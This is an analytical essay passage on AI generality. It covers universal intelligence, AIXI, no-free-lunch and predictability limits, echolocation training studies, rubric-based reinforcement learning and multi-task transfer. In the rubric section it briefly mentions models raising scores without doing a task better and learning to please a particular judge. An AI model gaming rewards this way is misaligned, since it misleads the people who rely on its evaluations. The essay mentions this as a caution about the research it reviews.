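The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight.

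An average over infinitely many environments can't give them all the same weight. Legg and Hutter chose their weights to reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They give the example of an intelligence test that asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. Almost everyone answers 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 for k = 5. The test counts 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler.

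The weights depend only on an environment's complexity, which is different from its difficulty. For example, an intricate world that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does is complex but easy.

The weighting strongly penalises specialists. If, for example, the shortest description of chess took 1,000 bits, perfect chess would add about 10⁻³⁰¹ to an agent's score. Raising the expected reward by 0.01 in a single 20-bit environment would add about 10⁻⁸. Deep Blue therefore scores lower than a trivial program that records which action has produced the most reward after each observation and usually repeats it.

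For the same reason, the score is a poor measure of the breadth people usually mean when they call humans general. Almost all of it comes from environments much simpler than any human occupation, so a doctor who also trained as a plumber would hardly raise their score. Legg and Hutter say they don't know how well a human would score. They consider the brain "quite specialised" because much of it processes information from the human senses, and they wonder whether some learning algorithms might do about as well. Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, was close to LeCun's position on this point 18 years before the dispute.

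The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure K. Switching languages changes each K by no more than a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for reasonable languages. But even a 20-bit change would alter a weight by a factor of about a million. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, accept in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that the choice of language may matter in practice. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

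No program can compute K exactly for every environment, so nobody can calculate an agent's true score. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that the measure is hard to turn into a practical test because a computer can only approach it in the limit.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score

The agent that maximises Υ is called AIXI. Hutter defined it mathematically, and nobody could build it. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about which environment it is in, and gives each a starting probability proportional to 2^(−K). It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every observation. It then considers all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

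If two hypotheses have complexities of 3 and 5 bits, AIXI starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the simpler one. An observation that had a probability of 0.1 under the simpler hypothesis and 0.9 under the other changes the odds to 0.4 to 0.9. If these were the only two hypotheses, AIXI would then give the more complex one a probability of 69%. Its preference for simplicity has a large effect when there is little evidence, but evidence can overcome it.

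AIXI does not need a separate instruction to explore. It tries something new whenever the information is likely to earn it enough reward later, and stops once it is certain enough about its environment.

No agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI on average across all computable environments, weighted in this way, but AIXI may do badly in a particular environment. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Anyone who says yes gets the note. By the 13th note, a sensible player says yes every time, but the 13th yes gets the player shot. A player not intelligent enough to see the pattern might say no and survive. An agent scores well on universal intelligence by making choices that are good given the evidence, even though they sometimes turn out badly.

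Genewein and colleagues point out that a specialised algorithm can also beat AIXI on a narrow set of tasks. They add that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so we should compare it with a language model's architecture and training method, not with the trained model. Like a newborn and unlike Deep Blue, AIXI begins with no skill at chess or anything else.

No computer can run AIXI, because it depends on K. Programs can approximate it, and their approximations improve with more computation, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly increasing computation to improve steadily.

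Goldfeder and colleagues deny that they confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. They take universal intelligence to mean acting intelligently across all computable environments, and Hassabis's general intelligence to mean being able to adapt to any computable task given enough time and resources. They think humans have neither kind of intelligence.

### A no-free-lunch theorem in miniature

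Goldfeder and colleagues argue that no AI could be truly general either. They cite Wolpert and Macready's 1997 "no free lunch" theorem, which they summarise as showing that no single learning algorithm or optimisation strategy works best for every problem.

There are 2⁴ = 16 functions that take two bits and return one, because each of the four possible inputs, 00, 01, 10 and 11, can have an output of 0 or 1. A learner sees the outputs of one of these functions for 00, 01 and 10 and has to predict its output for 11.

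Whichever three outputs the learner sees, exactly two of the 16 functions fit them, and these two give different outputs for the input 11. The learner's prediction is right for one and wrong for the other. There are eight possible sets of three outputs, so every learner is right for exactly 8 of the 16 functions. A learner that guesses by tossing a coin is also right half the time on average.

The result changes if some functions are more common than others. Of the 16 functions, the two constant ones and the four that copy or reverse a single bit ignore at least one input. Here, "simple" refers to these six, and "complex" refers to the ten that depend on both bits. The table shows how often two learners are right about the fourth output. One chooses the simple function whenever it can, and the other chooses the complex one.

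| How common the functions are | Learner that prefers simple functions | Learner that prefers complex functions |
|---|---|---|
| All equally common | 50% | 50% |
| Each simple one four times as common as each complex one | 76% | 24% |
| Each complex one four times as common as each simple one | 30% | 70% |

The 76% comes from giving each simple function a weight of 4 and each complex one a weight of 1, for a total of 34. Six of the eight pairs have one simple and one complex function, and the learner that prefers simple functions scores 4 on each of these pairs. In the other two pairs, both functions are complex, so the learner scores 1 on each pair whatever it predicts, which brings its score to 26 out of 34.

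A preference for simplicity helps a learner only where simple functions are common, and does harm where they are rare. This point supports LeCun, because any learner that does better than chance must favour some possibilities over others. Hassabis had already accepted it.

However, the 50% result depends on all functions being equally common. If they are, the three known outputs carry no information about the fourth, just as three tosses of a fair coin carry none about the next. No system could learn to predict the fourth output, so failing to do so isn't a sign of narrow intelligence.

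File compression shows that the real world is different. Fewer than 1 in 500 of all possible files of a given length can be compressed by ten bits or more, because there are too few shorter files for each to have its own compressed version. Yet ordinary software often shrinks a text file to less than half its size, so text must belong to a tiny, highly structured minority of possible files. A learner that favours this kind of structure could do well at a wide range of real tasks while failing at random ones. It would be specialised in the theorem's sense, but few people would call it narrow.

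Goldfeder and colleagues also put the theorem in terms of energy. A system that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This would be convincing if each task had to be learned separately, but learning one task often helps with others. For example, Huan and colleagues found that training a model on mathematics improved its programming. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure.

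### Counting the functions that a brain can compute

LeCun had already used a counting argument against human generality in a 2019 interview on Lex Fridman's AI Podcast. The nerve from one eye has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, the brain receives about a million bits from that eye. A function that recognises a pattern must return yes or no for every combination of those bits. LeCun said that the visual cortex can compute only a tiny fraction of all such functions, and concluded that humans are "ridiculously specialized".

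Ten fibres carrying one bit each, for example, have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. A function can give either of two answers for each combination, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ functions, or about 10³⁰⁸. A learner whose entire state fits in 100 bits has at most 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, so it can represent at most that many functions, or about 10³⁰. It can therefore compute no more than about one function in 10²⁷⁸.

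A million fibres allow 2^1,000,000 combinations of inputs and 2^(2^1,000,000) functions. LeCun gave the first figure as the number of functions, so the fraction he described is even smaller than he said.

The arithmetic is right, but it applies to every physical system. We could write any function of ten bits as a table of 1,024 answers on a few sheets of paper. A table for a million bits would need about 10^301,030 entries, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even a language model with 14 billion parameters, stored in 28 gigabytes, has too few bits to represent every function of 38 bits. If a system must compute most functions of a million bits to count as general, then no physical system can be general, and the standard can't help us compare humans with AI systems.

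Nearly all the functions outside the sliver also have no description much shorter than their own table, so a learner could only memorise them one answer at a time. Being unable to learn them is no great loss. It would be more worrying if people couldn't learn some functions that do have short, useful descriptions. Counting can't establish whether any such functions exist, because it doesn't identify which functions are in the sliver.

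LeCun's other example in the interview is better evidence of specialisation. He was sure that if a surgeon cut the optic nerve and reconnected its fibres in a fixed random order, the visual cortex would never learn to see as well as normal, even if the operation took place in infancy. Its neurons connect mainly to their neighbours, which is useful when nearby points in the world send signals to nearby neurons. After the operation, signals from nearby points would be scattered. As far as we know, nobody has tried this. The experiments on rewired ferrets don't test it, because the surgeons redirected the fibres from the eye to a new area without shuffling them.

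LeCun is probably right that the visual cortex couldn't learn the new arrangement, but people could discover it in other ways. A scientist with recordings from the shuffled nerve could look for fibres that tend to be active together, infer that they had once been neighbours, and build a device that puts the signals back in order. The list of which fibre belongs where would take only about 2.5 megabytes.

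Fridman asked why human intelligence feels so general if it isn't. LeCun answered that we can't imagine tasks beyond our comprehension, and gave the example of a gas. We can measure its pressure and temperature, but these are a tiny part of the information about every molecule's position and motion. There could be a strong pattern in that motion which we aren't wired to perceive. This is possible, but physicists worked out that gases consist of molecules, which nobody can see unaided. So human thought isn't necessarily limited to what humans can perceive.

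### No program can learn to predict everything

Hassabis's claim is also false if we take it literally. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg considers programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next digit. He gives them unlimited time, memory and data, and counts a sequence as learned if the program eventually stops making mistakes.

No program can learn every computable sequence. To defeat any given predictor of binary digits, we run it and always write the opposite of the digit it predicts. The resulting sequence is computable because the predictor is, and the predictor gets every digit wrong. For example, a predictor that guesses 0 at first and then always repeats the last digit is defeated by the simple sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on.

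A better predictor can learn that sequence, but it will fail on another one. Guessing at random doesn't help, since a suitable sequence can still keep the predictor at roughly chance level. If a computer could simulate how the brain works, the brain would fail on some computable sequence too. It is therefore too strong to say that brains or AI systems can learn anything computable.

The sequence that defeats a predictor can be generated by a program only slightly longer than the predictor's own. Legg infers that a predictor able to learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits must itself have a complexity of about n bits or more, so a powerful general predictor can't be simple. AIXI has a short definition only because it doesn't have to be computable. The result also limits what a newborn could learn, though the limit is very high. A learner that grew entirely from a genome of 6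 billion bits couldn't learn every sequence up to a complexity far above 6 billion bits, however long it lived.

Another result that Legg proves supports most of what Hassabis seems to have meant. One short predictor can learn every sequence that a program can generate in up to almost 2ⁿ steps for the nth digit. Once it has seen n digits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. It discards those whose output doesn't match the digits so far, and uses the first one left on its list to predict the next digit. The sequences it can't learn take so long to compute that nobody would encounter them in practice.

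So a single simple learner can, in principle, learn any computable pattern that anyone is likely to come across, but it needs an enormous amount of computation. After 50 digits, the predictor must run about 2⁵¹ programs for 2⁵¹ steps each, or roughly 5 × 10³⁰ steps in all. A computer that performs a billion billion steps a second would need about 160,000 years to predict the 51st digit.

Being a Turing machine is also not enough for learning. A laptop is an approximate Turing machine in the same sense as the brain, but it learns nothing until someone installs a program for learning. With Legg's predictor installed, it can learn everything just described, given enough time and memory. A patient clerk with unlimited paper could follow the same procedure by hand. This generality is real, but it is so common that we learn little about a particular system by finding that it has it. The same problem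 arose with the large network of random weights, which could in principle learn a huge range of tasks.

### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch makes a different claim for human universality. He holds that people are universal explainers, meaning roughly that they could come to understand anything that has an explanation. Because this claim is about understanding, people's failure to perceive or predict something doesn't directly refute it.

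Legg's proof shows why the difference matters. Suppose someone builds a perfect simulation of your brain and uses it to write a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of the one you predict. You would get every digit wrong, but you could easily understand how the sequence was made, because it takes only one sentence to explain. Similarly, Carlsen can understand how a chess program searches through moves even though he can't search as fast.

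Deutsch's claim is therefore consistent with both Legg's theorem and the Carlsen example, but it could still be false. To refute it, we would need to find something whose explanation no human could ever grasp, and we would have trouble recognising such an explanation. LeCun's claim about problems we can't imagine is hard to test for the same reason, since nobody can list those problems.

Researchers could partly test these two views. If an AI system found a reliable pattern that people had missed, researchers could see whether the system could teach it to people and how long that took. If people learned such patterns quickly in many cases, that would support Deutsch. If they repeatedly failed after years of effort, LeCun's view would look stronger, although a defender of Deutsch could always reply that they needed more time.

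### Learning in principle and learning at a feasible cost

Much of the dispute comes from different assumptions about resources, and both sides' statements about them can be true. Hassabis allows a learner as much time, memory and data as it needs. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have only finite memory, time and attention, even if brains are approximate Turing machines, which they consider far from obvious.

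Chess shows how much the two standards differ. Suppose a program examines a million positions before each move, and a person could do the same work by hand at one position a minute. The person would in principle play exactly as well as the program, but each move would take almost two years without sleep. A 40-move game would last about 76 years, which is too long to be practical.

Encryption can produce patterns that are learnable in principle but not in practice. A short program can use a secret 128-bit key to produce a stream of digits that looks random. Anyone who sees enough of the stream could find the key by trying all the possibilities. However, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys, and a computer that tried a trillion a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to go through them all. If the cipher has no weakness that allows a shortcut, no human or AI system can learn to predict the digits,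 even with unlimited data.

Goldfeder and colleagues similarly see no reason to expect that a system could plan well in arbitrary environments with little computation, because some standard planning problems quickly become intractable in the worst case. But worst cases may be rare, and Genewein and colleagues note that approximate solutions often do well in practice with far less computation than the worst case would require.

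So no system with feasible resources can be general across all computable tasks. How wide a range of structured, useful tasks a given system can learn is an open question, and the theorems don't rule out a very wide one. Nor do they establish how humans compare with a particular AI system, because that depends on how well each one's assumptions fit the tasks. Data, senses and the time that experiments take also limit what a system can learn.

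## Practical limits on where a general learner can succeed

A hospital's model that could learn any medical skill as quickly as the best doctors do might still never acquire some skills if it lacked the necessary data. If it received only chest X-rays, for example, it couldn't learn to tell a patient's blood type however long it trained, because X-rays don't show it. It would need access to blood tests.

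### What a learner needs besides capacity

The model also needs enough data. If a disease affects one person in 100,000 and a hospital treats 50,000 different patients a year, it will see about one case every two years. Pooling records from 500 similar hospitals would give about 250 cases a year. But even a large dataset can be too uniform. If staff scanned every pneumonia patient on one portable machine and everyone else on another, the model could get every answer right by recognising the machine, and another million scans from the same hospital wouldn't fix this.

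A learner also needs feedback on whether it succeeded. A radiologist who calls a shadow harmless may never hear that another hospital later found cancer. She could read scans for thirty years without getting better at that kind of case.

A general learner can run short of memory or computation even when its data and feedback are good. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI ported Bun, a codebase of 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. At ten tokens a line, the code would be 5 million tokens long. A model that can read only 1 million tokens at once could understand every file and still miss a conflict between two files that it never reads together. Notes and a sensible division of the work would help, so this limit depends on the surrounding software as well as the model.

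Some experiments take a long time because the process they study is slow. To find out whether taking a drug at fifty prevents dementia at seventy, researchers have to wait twenty years, unless they know of an earlier sign that reliably predicts the result. A million copies of a model could follow a million patients and pool what they learned, but that would not shorten the wait.

Finally, a learner may have to act. This is obvious for a trade like plumbing, since a model without a robot arm can't practise tightening a joint. It can also be true of decisions. Genewein and colleagues note that watching others can be insufficient for learning to make decisions, because it may not reveal what causes what. These invented hospital records show how that can happen:

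| | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 40 of 80 | 12 of 20 |
| Mild cases | 1 of 20 | 8 of 80 |
| All cases | 41 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

The drug helped in both severe and mild cases, yet twice as many patients died with it as without it, because doctors gave it mainly to the sickest. If the records leave out severity, a model that learns only from them could easily infer that the drug causes deaths. If the model could assign the drug at random, both groups would have about the same mix of severe and mild cases, and about 27.5% would die with the drug and 35% without it.

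### Human echolocation

Goldfeder and colleagues gave echolocation as an example of a skill that humans can't perform at a high level. Bats navigate by making calls and listening to the echoes. Some blind people do something similar with mouth clicks, but most people have never tried, so their lack of skill is weak evidence about their capacity.

In *Human click-based echolocation*, Norman, Dodsworth and colleagues (2021) trained 12 blind and 14 sighted adults, aged 21 to 79, who had little or no experience of echolocation. The training took 20 sessions of two to three hours over ten weeks. In one task, participants stood in front of two discs and clicked to work out whether the larger one was at the top or the bottom. In another, they judged which of four directions a long board pointed. They also used a keyboard to steer through virtual mazes while listening through headphones to clicks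 and echoes recorded in real corridors. For half an hour of each session, they practised outside the laboratory with a cane, while an experimenter followed close behind.

For comparison, seven blind people who had echolocated daily for more than ten years each did one session of some of the tasks, without training.

| Measure | First session | After training | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger disc (chance 50%) | 54% | 79% | 91% |
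| Direction of the board (chance 25%) | 38% | 69% | No significant difference |
| Mazes completed | 62% | 94% | No significant difference |
| Average time per maze | 119 seconds | 48 seconds | 67 seconds |

The maze figures after training come from the 14th session, because the researchers made the task harder after that. Participants also had to guess the position of the larger disc before they clicked, and their guesses were never better than chance. The improvement therefore came from learning to use clicks.

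The comparison with the experts makes the beginners' results look a little better than they should. The experts judged the discs and the board from a metre away, while the beginners started at 33 centimetres and moved back only after two sessions in a row with at least 90% correct. In the mazes, the experts had one session and the beginners had already had 13, so the beginners' faster times may be due more to practice with the mazes and the keyboard than to hearing echoes better. Only three to five experts did each task, so the tests could easily have missed a real difference.

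In the last two sessions, participants also tried mirror images of the mazes they knew and did about as well in them. They evidently hadn't just memorised which keys to press, although a mirror image is a fairly small change. The skill doesn't seem to carry over to hearing in general. Thaler and Norman (2021) report in *No effect of 10-week training in click-based echolocation on auditory localization* that such training didn't change how well blind people locate ordinary sounds.

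Age had little effect on how much people improved with the discs and the board, though younger people gained more speed in the mazes. Adult brains can apparently still adapt to this new use of hearing. In *Changes in primary visual and auditory cortex of blind and sighted adults*, Norman, Hartley and Thaler (2024) scanned 12 blind and 14 sighted people before and after ten weeks of echolocation training. After the training, the primary visual cortex responded more strongly to echoes in both groups combined. The rewired ferrets had shown a similar change, but their surgery took place very early in life.

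Three months after the training by Norman and colleagues, all 12 blind participants said they got around better, and 10 said they were more independent. One had stopped banging his head on a kitchen cupboard door because he could now hear that it was open. The study had no comparison group that learned some other skill, so part of the benefit may have come from greater confidence, which several participants mentioned.

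People can learn to echolocate, but not as precisely as bats. In *Human Click-Based Echolocation of Distance*, Thaler, De Vos and colleagues (2019) tested eight blind people who had practised daily for at least three years. They could detect that a disc 50 centimetres away had moved by about 3 centimetres. Bats can detect changes of a millimetre or less. Thaler and colleagues attribute the difference to the much higher frequencies of bat calls and, in some species, their shorter duration.

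According to *Mouth-clicks used by blind expert human echolocators*, an expert's click lasts about 3 milliseconds and is strongest between 2 and 4 kilohertz. Sound travels at about 343 metres per second, so its wavelength is 11 centimetres at 3 kilohertz and 7 millimetres at 50 kilohertz, a frequency that many bats use. Small objects reflect long waves poorly, so a mouth click would be useless for finding a mosquito. The click's length also makes fine timing difficult. If a surface moves a millimetre closer or farther away, its echo arrives about 6 microseconds earlier or later, a five-hundredth of the click's duration.

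No amount of practice will let a person produce or hear ultrasound. A device could emit and detect it, then convert the echoes into sounds people can hear. *People's Ability to Detect Objects Using Click-Based Echolocation* describes various echolocation aids that engineers have already built. The person would still have to learn what the new sounds mean, but the device would provide the signal they had lacked.

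Long practice doesn't guarantee a high level of skill either. In *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Evidence Accumulation in Human Click-Based Echolocation*, García-Lázaro and Teng (2026) played artificial clicks and echoes to four blind experts and asked whether an object was to the left or right. Their scores ranged from 56.5% to 99.5%, and the lowest scorer was a man with 24 years of practice. Untrained sighted people scored 51.8%, about what guessing would give. The recordings used a standard model of how a head alters sound, so they may have suited some people's ears better than others'.

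Goldfeder and colleagues are right if "a high level" of echolocation means the level of a bat. But if the standard is what helps a blind person cross a shopping centre, many people can learn it well, although *The Flexible Action System* still recommends a cane for obstacles on the ground.

### Fast and slow feedback

After each trial, the experimenter told the participant where the larger disc had been. Few skills outside a laboratory come with such prompt and reliable feedback.

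Board games give a learner exact feedback because the rules settle who won, which is why AlphaZero needed no human teacher. Mathematics can give similar feedback if proofs are written in a language such as Lean, which lets a computer check every step. Genewein and colleagues list recent AI work that includes hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many of them in Lean, and a proposed Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers. A checker can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement captures what mathematicians meant or that it matters, so feedback is less exact in some parts of mathematics.

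Long-term medical outcomes are much harder to learn from. Suppose a new version of a Go program wins 51% of its games against the old one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this advantage at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about 20,000 games, which a group of computers could play overnight. Now suppose a treatment lowers the share of patients who die within ten years from 10% to 9%. Detecting this difference to the same standard would take about 13,500 patients with the treatment and 13,500 without it. The sample sizes are similar, but each patient must be followed for ten years, and many will move away or change treatment in the meantime.

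Running a company is also hard to learn because nobody can run the same company twice. If a chief executive raises prices and profits fall two years later, the cause might be the prices, a recession or a rival's new product. Records from thousands of other companies would help, but they have the same problem as the hospital records, because companies that raise prices differ from those that don't. Some parts of the job give quick feedback. An online shop can show two prices to randomly chosen customers and compare sales within a week. A system might therefore become very good at setting prices but still have no reliable way to learn when to enter a new market.

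When a result takes a long time to appear, people often rely on an earlier measurement that predicts it. Doctors treat high blood pressure partly because it predicts strokes. Using an earlier measurement speeds up learning as long as it keeps predicting the result, but a drug can improve a measurement without helping the patient.

### Reinforcement learning without an answer key

Much of the recent progress of language models in mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program compares the model's answer with a known solution or runs tests on its code, and rewards the model if the answer passes. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that this method is useful only where there is a correct answer to check against.

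Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, replaced the correct answer with a checklist, or rubric. They had language models write a separate list of 7 to 20 items for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, based on reference answers. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then judged the answers of the model in training. In one version, the reward is

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets item j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the item's weight. An essential item has a weight of 1, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. Avoiding a common error counts for 0.9. Suppose that a reply about chest pain tells the patient to call an ambulance (essential), fails to ask when the pain began (important), mentions a follow-up visit (optional) and avoids a dangerous dose (an error to avoid). Its reward is 2.2 out of 2.9, or about 0.76. A list with a single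 item, "the answer is correct", gives the ordinary verifiable reward.

A simpler version, in which the judge read the whole list and gave the answer a single mark from 1 to 10, worked better. In a smaller experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained models on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with checklists written by doctors, and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Basis of the reward | Without a reference answer | With a reference answer |
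|---|---|---|
| One overall mark, no checklist | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| One overall mark, guided by a checklist | 32.0% | 35.9% |

The checklist and the reference answer each added about 8 points when used alone, and 12 when used together. Checklists written by doctors did about as well as the best ones written by language models, at 34.8%. So reinforcement learning can improve answers that no program can simply mark right or wrong. But much of the gain depended on someone already having a good answer, which nobody has for questions at the edge of medical knowledge.

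Another reason for caution is that GPT-4o-mini both gave the rewards in the main experiment and scored the HealthBench answers, so the trained model may partly have learned what this particular judge rates highly. The gains on multiple-choice science questions are more reassuring because those questions have fixed answers, but the gains were smaller, at most 7% in relative terms over training with one overall mark, compared with 31% on HealthBench.

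Later work extends the method and finds weaknesses in it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reviews attempts to use rubrics for open-ended questions and for mathematics, where they can penalise bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. *Open Rubric System* (2026) warns that when answers are scored one at a time, a model can still raise its score without doing the task any better. It proposes comparing answers in pairs instead.

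These methods extend reinforcement learning beyond tasks that a program can check to tasks where a judge can recognise a good answer. They don't provide feedback on what happens when someone acts on the answer. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, for example, no patient took the advice. If the hospital rewarded its model for reports that radiologists approve of, the model could learn to write such reports very well, but the reward wouldn't train it to correct mistakes that all the radiologists make.

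### Limits that apply to every intelligence

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that would apply even to a superintelligence. Most of them have a part that no system can escape and a part that better tools or more data could ease.

| Limit | What no system can escape | What could improve |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing information takes energy | How close machines come to these bounds |
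| Real time | Processes that nobody can simulate accurately run at their own pace | Simulations, and the number of experiments at once |
| Physical manipulation | Some arrangements of matter are impossible to build, and building takes time and energy | Tools, robots and factories |
| Observability | Knowledge is incomplete and measurements have finite precision | Instruments and data |
| Complexity | The worst cases of some problems need far too much computation | Computers and approximate methods |
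| Logic | No program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop | Answers to many particular cases |

Physical limits are mostly too far from what current systems reach to explain why a system fails at something today. At room temperature, for instance, erasing one bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and current computers use far more.

Limits on what can be observed matter early, and better instruments may relax them only slowly. Suppose that small errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measurements twice as precise would then extend the forecast by two days. Extending it by ten days would require measurements 32 times as precise, and extending it by thirty days would require about 33,000 times the precision. More intelligence could help people build better instruments or simulations, but it couldn't replace information that nobody had collected.

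A problem with a huge number of possible solutions can still be practical to solve. A delivery driver with 20 stops, counting the depot, has about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible round trips, but good methods quickly find the shortest or nearly the shortest without examining them all. Logical limits also leave room for a lot of useful work. No general method can determine whether every program will stop, but programmers can often prove that a particular one will.

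Genewein and colleagues warn that it isn't easy to tell from their list whether a particular feat is possible. Their examples are "curing" ageing, simulating a whole human brain, and restoring the climate and biodiversity of pre-industrial times. Because a treatment's effects on ageing have to be observed in real time, confirming that it adds thirty healthy years would probably take decades, unless researchers had an early sign they could trust. But we can't infer from this limit whether such a treatment exists.

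## One general system or many specialists

A hospital that wants help with X-rays, skin rashes and staff rotas could use one model for everything, use several specialised models with software that sends each job to the right one, or pay a company to build a new specialist for each new need. Any of these arrangements might cover all the jobs, but the general capacity would be in the model in the first case, in the set of models in the second, and in the company's development process in the third. AlphaZero's general capacity was in the development process, since each trained network played only one game.

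### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues, who deny that humans are general, want researchers to replace AGI as a goal with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI can learn to outdo humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. It needn't have any of these skills at the start. They propose measuring a system by how quickly it acquires new skills.

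The speed metric doesn't quite match the definition. A system that masters nine new tasks in a day each but never learns a tenth is faster than one that takes a month over each task and masters all ten, but only the slower system could meet the definition. Speed also needs a unit, because a system might learn a task in an hour but use a million examples to do it. Chollet's definition, which Goldfeder and colleagues consider the closest to their own, handles this better because it accounts for priors and experience. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open what makes a task useful, so two people could accept their definition and disagree about whether a system satisfies it.

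They also argue for specialists, with the slogan that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the AI that folds our laundry. SAI sounds like a generalist, since it can learn every useful human task, but the two ideas are compatible if the slogan is about skill and SAI is about learning capacity. One adaptable system could produce both a protein specialist and a laundry specialist. Whatever produces the specialists must be able to learn a very wide range of things, so SAI still depends on broad learning capacity.

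### Proteins and laundry

Goldfeder and colleagues argue for specialised systems on the grounds that capacity and computation are finite, so a system can gain more on a task if it doesn't use them on unrelated ones. They draw a comparison with ecology, where a generalist organism has traits that suit several environments but never the ideal combination for any of them. Their main example from AI is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. They expect that a system that also had to fold laundry would predict them less well than a specialist.

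This is very likely true if both systems have the same total resources and the tasks have nothing in common. The size of the loss is less clear. Suppose the error on a task is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the computation spent on it. Splitting a budget equally between two unrelated tasks would raise the error on each by only 3.5%, and splitting it among a hundred would raise it by 26%. With an exponent of −0.5, splitting the budget between just two tasks would raise the error on each by 41%.

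One combined system can need less training than many specialists when their tasks share groundwork. If each of ten tasks needs 900 hours of training on shared basics and 100 hours of its own, ten separate systems need 10,000 hours and one combined system needs 1,900. Reading an X-ray report and reading a discharge letter share a lot, while predicting a protein's shape and handling a wet shirt probably share very little.

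In practice, the budgets also differ, because a developer can spread the cost of a general model over millions of users. A hospital may therefore have to choose between a specialist that cost a million dollars and a general model that cost a billion. The general model could be better at the job even if the specialist delivers more performance per dollar.

A specialist can also be built from a general system. Someone could take the best general system, train it further on proteins, and keep the new version only if it does better at them. The resulting specialist would be at least as good at proteins as the general system, but much of its skill would come from broad training.

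Goldfeder and colleagues allow one exception to their claim: a broad system might match the specialist if it recovers specialisation internally, for example through separate modules. This makes the claim hard to refute, because if a broad model equalled AlphaFold, a defender could say it must contain a protein specialist. A better test would fix the size and training budget in advance, then train one copy of a design on proteins alone and another on proteins and laundry. AlphaFold's success shows how well a purpose-built system can do, but not how much worse it would have done if it had also been trained on a second task.

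### How tasks help or harm each other

Negative transfer occurs when learning one task makes a system worse at another. Goldfeder and colleagues say this can happen because tasks compete for a network's capacity or because their gradients conflict. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) defines two gradients as conflicting if their cosine similarity is negative, meaning they point more than 90 degrees apart.

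In an imaginary network with only two weights, the protein task would improve fastest if training moved the weights in the direction (4, 0), and the laundry task if it moved them in the direction (−1, 1). Ordinary joint training adds these directions and moves the weights by (3, 1). For a small step, each task's gain is proportional to the dot product of the direction that improves it fastest and the change in the weights. The protein task gains 12 and the laundry task loses 2, because the protein gradient is larger. Gradient surgery first removes from each direction the part that opposes the other, which leaves (2, 2) for proteins and (0, 1) for laundry. These add up to (2, 3), so the protein task gains 8 and the laundry task gains 1.

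Conflict between tasks' gradients predicts negative transfer poorly. *ForkMerge* (2023) reports that the two are not strongly correlated, and that negative transfer can be worse when the gradients agree closely. *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (2024) finds almost no correlation between the amount of conflict and how well the tasks generalise. This may be because a gradient describes only the next small step on the training data, while transfer depends on how the system handles new data after thousands of steps.

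In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) looked for where training on one skill damages another inside a language model with 4 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning to train it on programming, then mathematics, then question answering, then creative writing. Its mathematics score rose from 59.6 to 66.5 during the mathematics stage, fell to 59.9 after question answering, and ended at 57.7, below its level before mathematics training. Yet during joint training, the gradients for mathematics and question answering were almost at right angles across the full model, so overall they neither reinforced nor opposed each other.

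The tasks interfered with each other through shared neurons. In each layer, about two thirds of the neurons most active in mathematics were also among the most active in question answering. Any two tasks shared fewer than a third of the neurons that training changed most. Training on one task could therefore alter a few neurons another task relied on, even if the two mostly changed different parts of the network. Training on programming and training on mathematics tended to change their shared neurons in the same direction, which may explain why training on programming helped with mathematics.

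Briefly training the model on mathematics again brought the score back to 66.0, with limited effects on the other skills. As in the earlier fine-tuning experiments, this quick recovery suggests that much of the skill had survived. Ding and colleagues also trained a model on all four subjects together, but it did worse at mathematics than a model trained on mathematics alone.

Broad training did better in a similar experiment. In *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), researchers used reinforcement learning to train five copies of another 4-billion-parameter model as specialists, one each in mathematics, programming, science, following instructions and using software tools. They trained a sixth copy on all five subjects together. They also combined the specialists by having a single model learn from the specialist in each question's subject. The table shows average scores over two tests per field, except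 for tool use, which had one.

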